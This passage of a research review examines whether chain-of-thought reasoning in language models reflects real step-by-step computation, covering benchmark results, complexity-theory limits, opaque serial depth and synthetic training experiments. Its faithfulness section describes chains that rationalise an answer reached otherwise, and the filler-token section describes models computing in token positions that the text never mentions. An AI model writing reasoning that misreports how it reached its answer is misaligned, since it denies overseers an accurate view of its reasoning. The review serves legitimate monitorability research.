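# Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Language Model Agents: Step-by-Step Reasoning or Pattern Matching?

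## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what it is meant to change

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. The technique became known in 2022, when it greatly raised the scores of the largest models of the time on arithmetic word problems. The strongest commercial models now write such steps without being asked. Many people hope that writing steps also forces a model to work through how a situation behaves, whereas a model that answers at once may return whatever answer usually goes with similar text.

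A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In each forward pass, the model runs the text so far through its layers once and computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Each pass works from everything written so far, including the model's own earlier words, so writing down intermediate steps could affect the answer.

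If the prompt calls for a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it, the model has to do the whole calculation in the pass that produces the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, describes this as "no scratch work, no checking". A pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do. If the model writes steps first, each result becomes part of the input to later passes.

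### From worked examples to trained reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got these steps by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, each made of a question, a chain of thought and an answer. They did not train the model further, whereas earlier researchers had trained models on written solutions, which people had to produce at some cost. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the text works out that the cans hold six balls before adding five and six. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

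On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. But models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and did no better than with direct answers, and on one-step problems even the large models gained little or got worse. To test where the gain came from, Wei and colleagues also had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as direct answering, so extra tokens alone did not help these models, and neither did steps written after the answer.

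The worked examples turned out to be optional. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples still did better on both. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the same sentence.

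Some of these gaps need careful interpretation. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after four people flip it or leave it alone, Kojima and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 12.8% with direct answers to 91.4% with step-by-step reasoning. But 12.8% is much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. When they used a plainer phrase to extract the answer, the direct score was 53.8%, close to chance, and the step-by-step score was 87.8%. The improvement is real, but much of the larger gap came from how the experimenters collected the direct answers.

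An agent is a language model that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result, so it needs to reason at many points. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written thoughts to what an agent may do at each step. An ordinary action, such as a search or a move in a game, changes the environment or brings back an observation. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ is only added to the current context $c_t$, so the model next reads $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and the thought can affect the environment only through later actions. In one household text game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink basin that did not contain it. Thoughts let the agent record what it had found and what remained to do. On two question-answering tasks with a Wikipedia search tool, though, adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two percentage points.

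All of this is now history, in the sense that developers have moved the reasoning out of the prompt and into training. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a recipe. For each question, its first version, R1-Zero, produced 16 attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the required place. Training then compared each attempt with its siblings,

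$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Nobody supplied model solutions to imitate. Over the course of training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew steadily longer.

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step is mostly redundant. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3 and related models, says the instruction is unnecessary and can even hinder performance. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that it brought reasoning models only marginal gains and made them take 20 to 80% longer. Such prompts are still useful in some cases. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to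 "think" or outline its steps when developers switch reasoning off. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes models that decide for each request whether to reason and how much, and notes that a phrase in the user's message can still influence that decision.

As of late 2026, developers cannot turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects requests to do so in GPT-6.2 Astra. This rules out the simplest experiment, which is to run the same model with and without written steps. The companies also withhold the raw reasoning text. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. When OpenAI began withholding the text with o1, it gave two reasons, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, summarised as policy compliance and competitive advantage. Outside researchers who need the full text, or a way to turn reasoning off completely,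 have to work with open models or older ones.

### A lock that three events toggle

Suppose a file starts locked. A background job then toggles the lock three times, where a toggle unlocks a locked file and locks an unlocked one. The log records each toggle but never the new state. Is the file locked now?

"Locked" is the only state that the text mentions. A model that picks up the stated value and repeats it answers "locked", which is wrong. A model that writes the state after each event produces something like this:

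- Start: locked.
- After the first toggle: unlocked.
- After the second toggle: locked.
- After the third toggle: unlocked.

The answer is "unlocked". Each line depends only on the line above it and one event, so the model doesn't have to process the whole history in a single pass.

The puzzle closely resembles the coin task that Wei and colleagues introduced. They tested models on sequences with more flips than any example in the prompt. Direct answering failed on these sequences, while the largest models did much better with a chain of thought, though still worse than on the lengths shown in the examples. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) has since turned the lock version into an experiment on agents.

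One correct answer does not reveal how a model got it. Compare three procedures on four versions of the story:

| What happens to the file | True state | Repeat the stated value | Flip once per event | Apply what each event did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts locked, three toggles | unlocked | locked | unlocked | unlocked |
| Starts locked, two toggles | locked | locked | locked | locked |
| Starts unlocked, three toggles | locked | unlocked | locked | locked |
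| Starts locked, three attempted toggles, the second fails | locked | locked | unlocked | locked |

Repeating the stated value is right half the time, and it would always be right on a test made up of two-toggle stories. Flipping the value once per event produces tidy intermediate states and is right in three cases out of four. In those three cases, its text is identical to that of the procedure that reads the events, and the two differ only when a toggle fails. Writing out steps therefore does not prove that the steps track the situation.

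### Pattern matching and mechanistic reasoning

Pattern matching means choosing an output because the input resembles training text, without working through the relations that determine the answer in this case. Mechanistic reasoning means deriving the output from the steps or causes that determine the answer. If someone changes a decisive fact but leaves the wording almost intact, a pattern matcher still gives the familiar answer, while a mechanistic reasoner's answer changes with the fact.

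Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made this kind of change to 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick. Nine recent models, all with their thinking modes off, got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. They answered about half of the altered riddles as if there were still a trick. A hundred human participants did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

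A further check on memory makes pattern matching the likely explanation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Ignorance would not explain the second result. The experiment did not test chain-of-thought prompting, since the models gave an answer with only one sentence of explanation, but it shows the problem the method is meant to fix.

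It also shows that the contrast is one of degree. The models got half of the altered riddles right, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped searching for a trick in most cases. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4, even while writing out steps, was substantially more accurate when the correct output was probable text than when it was improbable, a difference that would not affect a purely symbolic procedure. Human reasoning is not a clean standard of comparison either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that human performance on logic problems depends heavily on their content, and argues that everyday human reasoning shares mechanisms with that of language models.

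Other researchers distinguish reasoning from pattern matching differently. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) formally defines pattern matching as treating two fragments of input as interchangeable because they led to identical outputs in the contexts they shared during training. This substitution can succeed on new combinations, and it succeeds more often when the training data contain more of these shared contexts. A correct answer to an unseen question is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which each intermediate result determines the next step and when to stop. The lock story barely meets this definition, since its events fix the number of steps in advance, but it is still a useful test because a reader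 can check every intermediate state.

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) doubts that the word "reasoning" fits at all. On this view, a language model is a fixed map from contexts to probabilities for the next token, and text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in that map, with no guarantee of logical consistency. I agree that there is no guarantee, but such a map might implement any of the three procedures in the table, so the description does not settle which one a given model follows. Changing the facts and checking whether the answer changes can at least rule some out.

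Mechanistic reasoning can be confused with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute. Reasoning is mechanistic when the answer depends on the right features of the problem. An interpretability researcher might identify the exact circuit that repeats the stated value, but a model that only repeats that value is not reasoning mechanistically.

### Three questions about the written steps

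An experimenter can test whether written steps change a model's decision by giving it the same story about a lock twice, asking once for a direct answer and once for an answer with written steps. If the answer changes from "locked" to "unlocked", the steps made a difference. The early gains on word problems are evidence of this kind, and they don't yet show how the steps helped.

To see whether the change carries over to unfamiliar problems, experimenters test the model out of distribution, meaning on problems that differ from the training data in some stated way. For example, they might use thirty toggles instead of three, or include a toggle that fails. This matters because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, the worked examples for their coin task at its original length already contained a perfect solution, and the model only had to repeat the steps with new names.

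The degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer is usually called faithfulness. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached its answer. They added in the same sentence that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question", and elsewhere they declined to say whether the network is really reasoning. People have quoted the window description more often than the caveat.

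A chain of thought can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose the file in the story sits in a folder called "unlocked", and the folder's name tips the model towards its answer. The model then writes out three accurate toggles that end at "unlocked". Every line is true, including the conclusion, but the text is a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification for an answer already settled. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found sound logic in 48, but this chain would also pass such a check. Reinforcement learning of the sort DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero does not ensure faithfulness either, because the reward depended on the final answer and the format, so a chain that misreported how the model reached its answer would have received the same reward.

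## Theory: what writing out steps allows a model to compute

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network processes the result. Each layer can use only what the layer before it has produced. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers, so a 60-layer model gets 60 rounds of processing before it produces a token, whether the prompt is ten words or ten thousand. A single forward pass therefore has a fixed limit on its serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another.

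Writing out a token avoids this limit. The token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, which is the only way a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom. If the token is an intermediate result, such as "unlocked" in the story about the file, the next pass can use all its layers to build on that result. With $T$ such tokens, the longest chain of dependent computations grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

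### What a fixed number of layers rules out

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The standard complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input length $n$ grows. In this table, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

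| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | Solvable by circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs |
| $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | The same, with extra gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| $\mathsf{NC}^1$ | Solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like $\log n$ |
| $\mathsf{L}$ | Solvable by a computer whose working memory grows like $\log n$ |
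| $\mathsf{P}$ | Solvable by a computer in polynomial time |
| $\mathsf{P/poly}$ | Solvable by circuits of any depth, with a separate circuit for each input length |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. They widely believe, but have not proved, that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$. The cup example below depends on this conjecture.

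Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer directly inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes if the transformer first writes $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. Writing $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that some transformer can then solve, they proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

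The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. A transformer that writes about $t(n)$ tokens can therefore solve every problem in the first set and none outside the second.

The benefit of writing out steps depends on how many the model writes. With about $\log n$ tokens, a transformer stays within $\mathsf{L}$, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that such a short chain would help solve. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to $n$, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed set. The lock is a finite-state machine with two states. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems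 in $\mathsf{P}$.

The proof is by construction. To imitate a finite-state machine, the transformer writes one state per token. Each pass reads the old state from the token just written, uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, and uses a feedforward network to look up the new state. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes what changed at each step, and later passes search back for the latest change to the memory cell they need. People hope a chain of thought works much like this, with each step computed from what the model has already written.

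The construction relies on an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and ignores the rest. Each position may look only at earlier positions, not at itself, and the network must be able to normalise a chosen part of its internal state separately. The upper limits require none of these assumptions. Both the construction and the upper limits assume that the number of bits per number grows like $\log n$, which is just enough to represent a position in the text.

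*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes transformers that use a fixed number of bits per number, as real hardware does, and round after every addition. Such a transformer can compute only functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ when it answers directly. The same limit holds with about $\log n$ steps, because the possible chains of that length are few enough for a circuit to check them all in parallel. But with $T$ steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing the value of one gate per token. With polynomially many steps, it can therefore compute any function in $\mathsf{P/poly}$. This class is larger than $\mathsf{P}$ because Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

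They also use this to explain why Wei and colleagues gained nothing from a row of dots, because the crucial step in the construction is writing the result back, and a dot carries no result. The overall picture has held up since. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and that written steps take them beyond it.

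### Five cups and one lock

Put five cups in a row, A to E, and shuffle them repeatedly, where each shuffle may rearrange the whole row. A model that writes the arrangement after each shuffle might produce this:

- Start: A B C D E.
- Swap the first and third cups: C B A D E.
- Move the last cup to the front: E C B A D.
- Swap the second and fifth cups: E D B A C.

Each line depends only on the line above it and one shuffle. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine with 120 states can track them, and writing one arrangement per shuffle is enough to do the same.

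Without the written lines, the model can't just count how often each shuffle occurs, because the order matters. Moving the last cup to the front before making the two swaps, for example, would give B D E C A. But two shuffles in a row amount to one larger shuffle, so a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds of this and a thousand take ten, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed stack of layers can perform. A cleverer method might exist, but Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as anything in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem at every length in a single pass.

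Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task from scratch. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. With the intermediate arrangements written out, the transformers solved the task. Control networks had the same arrangements as extra training targets but never received them as input, and they did not solve the task well. The gain therefore came from feeding the arrangements back in, not from richer training data alone.

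Large models may never reach the theorem's limit in practice, because it applies only to long enough sequences. Combining a million shuffles takes only about 20 rounds of pairing, so a model with 60 or more layers might, in principle, have enough depth for any sequence it is likely to be given. If such a model fails on 15 shuffles, the theorem does not explain the failure. Training probably never taught it the pairing method.

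The lock puzzle is easier still, because the answer depends only on whether the number of toggles is odd, not on their order. A fixed-depth network with $\log n$ bits of precision can count the toggles and test the count, so one pass is enough in principle. With fixed precision, one pass is not enough once the input is long enough, because no $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuit can tell odd from even at every length. Neither limit matters for three toggles, so a model that answers "locked" has enough depth to answer correctly.

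### How much depth real models have

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without end, and they give no figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, supply one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do between points that a person can read. To define it, they treat the whole run, with all its passes, as one large circuit and mark the readable nodes, such as the written tokens. For each readable node $u$, they consider every circuit $C$ of polynomial size that computes $u$ from other readable nodes:

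$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u} \; \min_{C \text{ computes } u} \text{depth}(C).$$

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so they add up the depth of each operation in the network, which gives an upper bound. Adding $m$ numbers, for example, takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest. In the largest model, doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a longer prompt adds almost no serial depth. Each token the model writes, however, allows up to 11,662 more operations in sequence.

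Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between rounds, and at 1.1 times if they can.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a more specific rule. A token counts as readable only if it got its meaning from pretraining on material people can understand, and if developers have not since added other kinds of output or retrained the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change a token's status, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. Under this rule, no open-source model that writes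 a chain of thought has an opaque serial depth above 17,000, and this maximum has grown little in recent years. Architectures that loop internal states back through the network could raise it greatly. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

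All these numbers are upper limits. A model may use only a small part of its depth on a given question, and which part it uses depends on what it has learned.

### When training makes the steps useful

Merrill and Sabharwal state that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Other research starts from the training data.

Suppose that someone asks a model about the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name Paris, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts put France next to the climate of its capital. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that steps help because training data are local in this sense: each text covers a few closely related things. If $B$ carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$, a model can combine two relations that it has seen often,

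$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A),$$

and so reach one that it has never seen directly.

They proved this for a simple case, in which variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. When the idealised learner in the proof directly estimates one variable from another that it never appeared with, it gives each of the $k$ possible values probability $1/k$. If it goes through the variables in between, its estimate is on average $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)/k$, where $p$ is the true probability and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. This average differs from $p$ by $1-\lambda$ times as much as the direct estimate does. With two possible values, $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the chained one averages 0.82.

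Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables and tested their estimates for pairs of variables that never appeared together in training. Generating intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate when each training sample covered variables that were close together in the network. It did not help substantially when the samples covered nearly all the variables. It also did not work well when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model had no reliable links to chain together. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help either, so the benefit in this setting came from the content of the steps rather than their number.

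When direct prediction failed, the models tended to rely on how common each value was overall, regardless of what the question said about the other variable. This is a crude kind of pattern matching, and relevant steps corrected it. But when two variables had often appeared together in training, direct estimates were already almost perfect, so an answer given without steps is not necessarily a poor one.

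Writing out steps can also strengthen a bias. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and found that it strongly favoured option C. Asking it to think step by step made the bias so much worse that it never chose D, although the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. They explain this with the same picture, in which a chain moves from one association to the next and later associations may reinforce a bias in the first. The model was small and had only 100 tokens to reason in, so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

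### States, and text that only looks like reasoning

Locality within the chain of thought may matter as much as locality in the training texts. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) considers training data in which the last $c$ tokens determine which tokens may come next. Chains of thought are then paths through a de Bruijn graph, which has a node for every possible run of $c$ tokens and an arrow wherever adding one token turns one run into another. With $c = 2$, adding "z" to "xy" leads to the node "yz".

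A model that has learned all the arrows can follow paths it has never seen, and there are far fewer arrows than paths. For example, a row of 20 forks, each with two arrows to the next, has 40 arrows but more than a million complete paths. Nadgir and colleagues proved that, if training samples are random complete paths, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the complete paths is at most the number of arrows divided by $\epsilon$. For the 20 forks and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is at most 800 samples. They also constructed graphs in which short paths cover every arrow, so training on short problems can in principle prepare a model for much longer ones.

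This advantage disappears if the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, because there are too many different contexts to learn individually. The model then has to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples. On this account, step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition are two ends of a scale, and a model's place on it depends on how its training data are written.

Their main experiment fits this well. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations such as $-4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122$. In one version of the training data, the solutions listed only the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. In another, the solutions also gave the resulting equation after each operation, so the text always contained the current state.

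| What the model wrote before its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Operations, with the current equation after each | 97.3% |

The list of operations looks like reasoning, but it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. When models wrote such a list, 16.6% of their correct answers followed an incorrect derivation. The models that wrote down every equation almost never reached a correct answer through incorrect steps.

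Extra length does not explain the difference. On a second task, about where different people believe an object is, a model that restated each event and then the full state was right 86.6% of the time. A model that restated each event but described only what had changed was right 43.8% of the time, though it wrote almost as much.

But dependence on the written state also makes a model vulnerable to errors in it. Nadgir and colleagues replaced some operations with random ones, which a careful solver could undo. When they did this with a probability of 30% at each step, the model that wrote every equation got 190 answers right, against 428 for the model that wrote only operations. One wrong equation spoiled all the later ones. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the model tended to solve that problem instead, which suggests that its answers depended on its written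 steps even when they were wrong.

Large models seem to work partly in this way too. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K when its context was limited to the question and the last 70 tokens of its reasoning. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got nothing right. On harder problems it needed the last 400 to 900 tokens, still less than 15% of its full reasoning. This is good evidence that recent text holds most of the information needed for the next step, but it does not show that each step is a valid deduction.

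### Learning steps from final answers alone

The equation models learned from written solutions, whereas DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero learned to write long reasoning from rewards mainly for correct final answers. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that such rewards can also teach a model to write out steps in a much simpler setting. The prompt contains the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the end of that chain. It may write any number of intermediate points, and it gets a reward of 1 if the first endpoint it writes is correct.

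This puzzle is at least as hard as the five-cup problem, because that problem can be turned into it. Under the usual conjecture, then, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it at every length in one step. A single-layer transformer can solve it if it writes out the steps along the chain. However, the reward does not require an efficient route, so a model that moves back and forth along the correct chain will also eventually reach the right end and earn the same reward.

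Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training nevertheless leads to the direct walk, provided that enough of the examples start near the end of their chain. The model then handles longer chains than those it trained on. Without such easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. Even after exponentially long training, the model behaves almost as it did at the start. Intuitively, a model that moves more or less at random will sometimes reach the end from one or two steps away, and the forward step rewarded there is the same one that a long chain needs. From far away, an early forward step barely changes the chance of success, so the reward provides almost no training signal.

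The proof covers a transformer with a single simplified layer, which is far simpler than R1-Zero. The researchers also report experiments on synthetic data and on Qwen-based models trained on mathematics that agree with the theory. The result makes it plausible that rewarding answers can produce real step-by-step procedures. It also means that two models could receive the same reward but differ completely in how well they solve a longer problem.

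### Computing over dots

None of these theorems requires a model to use its written steps the way a reader would. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters to compute while writing only dots. Its task, 3SUM, was to decide whether any three items in a list of number tuples add up to zero in every place, modulo 10. On lists of 12 items, it was right 100% of the time if it wrote a row of dots before answering. Networks trained to answer directly reached 66%, close to chance, even with five times as many training steps.

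Dots can help because every extra token gives the network another position to compute in. The activations at one dot can hold the sum of the first and second items, those at another the sum of the first and third, and a later layer can check whether any remaining item completes a triple. To confirm that the network used the dots to compute its answer, Pfau and colleagues froze most of the trained network and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available.

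This does not contradict the theorems. All the dots are known in advance, so the network processes them in parallel and gains width but no serial depth. A transformer stays inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even with polynomially many dots. The dots help with 3SUM because that problem splits into many small, independent checks. If the conjecture holds, they would not help with long enough cup sequences.

The network stayed at about 71% accuracy when trained on dots alone. It learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples included the pairwise sums, written so that it could compute them in parallel. It almost never learned to use them from examples in which each step depended on the one before, as in most human reasoning. That may be why commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler.

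Newer models do gain something from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a task that involves looking up a fact and then using it to find a letter. The filler had to come after the question, when the task was already in the model's context.

The same thing could happen with ordinary words. A model might write three fluent sentences about a lock and use those token positions to compute something the sentences never mention. If a task needs more serial depth than one pass can provide, the model has to pass intermediate results through the tokens it writes. Even then, the theorems do not guarantee that the model uses those tokens to represent what a reader would take them to mean.

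## Training experiments on whether written steps generalise

The proofs about learning to reason in steps cover very simple networks, so researchers also train real models and test them on problems that differ from the training data. This is hard to do with a commercial model because its developers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a puzzle that looks new closely resembles a training example. With an artificial task, researchers generate every example themselves, so they know exactly which operations, combinations and lengths the training data contains. A program can also check each written step as well as the answer.

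### Letters that move and change

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a task called DataAlchemy out of letters. Each problem is a string of two to six letters and a list of operations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. If the problem is APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY, state that F2 remains, and answer CCYN. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on chains like this one.

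A response counted as correct only if the whole chain matched:

| What was new in the test | Example of training data | Example of test | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new operations or combinations | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| The combination | F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 | F2 then F2 | 0.01% |
| One operation | F1 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| Both operations | F1 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0% |
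| The length of the string | four letters | three or five letters | 0% |

The errors were systematic. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote that F2 remained and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. In the test of new combinations, models always got the intermediate string right but almost never the answer. Even the 0.01% accuracy was luck, because the wrong second operation happens to give the right result for strings such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

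Models also gave correct answers after writing wrong intermediate steps, so a correct answer in this setting was poor evidence that the model had followed the instructions. A model trained on F1 then F2 answered every problem correctly when the order was reversed, but its intermediate string was always wrong. It wrote the chain it had learned, and the answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that order did matter, accuracy fell to zero.

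Changes in length and format caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings tended to write four letters whatever the problem. Models trained on only one number of steps failed on others. Inserting, deleting or replacing more tokens in the question steadily lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage when it is pushed beyond training distributions".

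They also give a mathematical argument. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. If the loss on a problem is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

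where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. This is a ceiling on the error, so it cannot show that a model will fail. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the ceiling is at least $B$, the worst loss possible. If the test combinations never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the bound is compatible with anything from perfect performance to complete failure. It also holds for any model, whether or not it writes steps.

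The zeros in the table mean different things. Training only on F1 gives no information about what F2 means, and a person couldn't work it out either, so the two tests with new operations provide little evidence about reasoning. The test of new combinations is fairer because the training data included both operations. But with only two operations, holding out F2–F2 leaves training data in which F1 always follows an initial F2. The rule "after F2, apply F1" therefore fits every training example as well as "apply whichever operation comes next", and the models learned the first rule. This is clear evidence of pattern matching, though nothing in the training data favoured the second rule.

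When Zhao and colleagues added a small amount of further training in which only about 0.015% of the data came from the missing combination, models quickly learned to handle it. They regard such training as a patch that slightly widens what is familiar to the model. But the result also supports the view that the models could already perform both operations and needed only a few examples to rule out the shortcut.

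Exact matches also fell from 100% to zero when the test strings contained only letters from the training data, in orders the model had not seen. Unfamiliar letters cannot explain this failure. Moving the first letter to the end is the same operation whatever the string, so a model that had learned it should have got these strings right.

### Short chains that extend to longer ones

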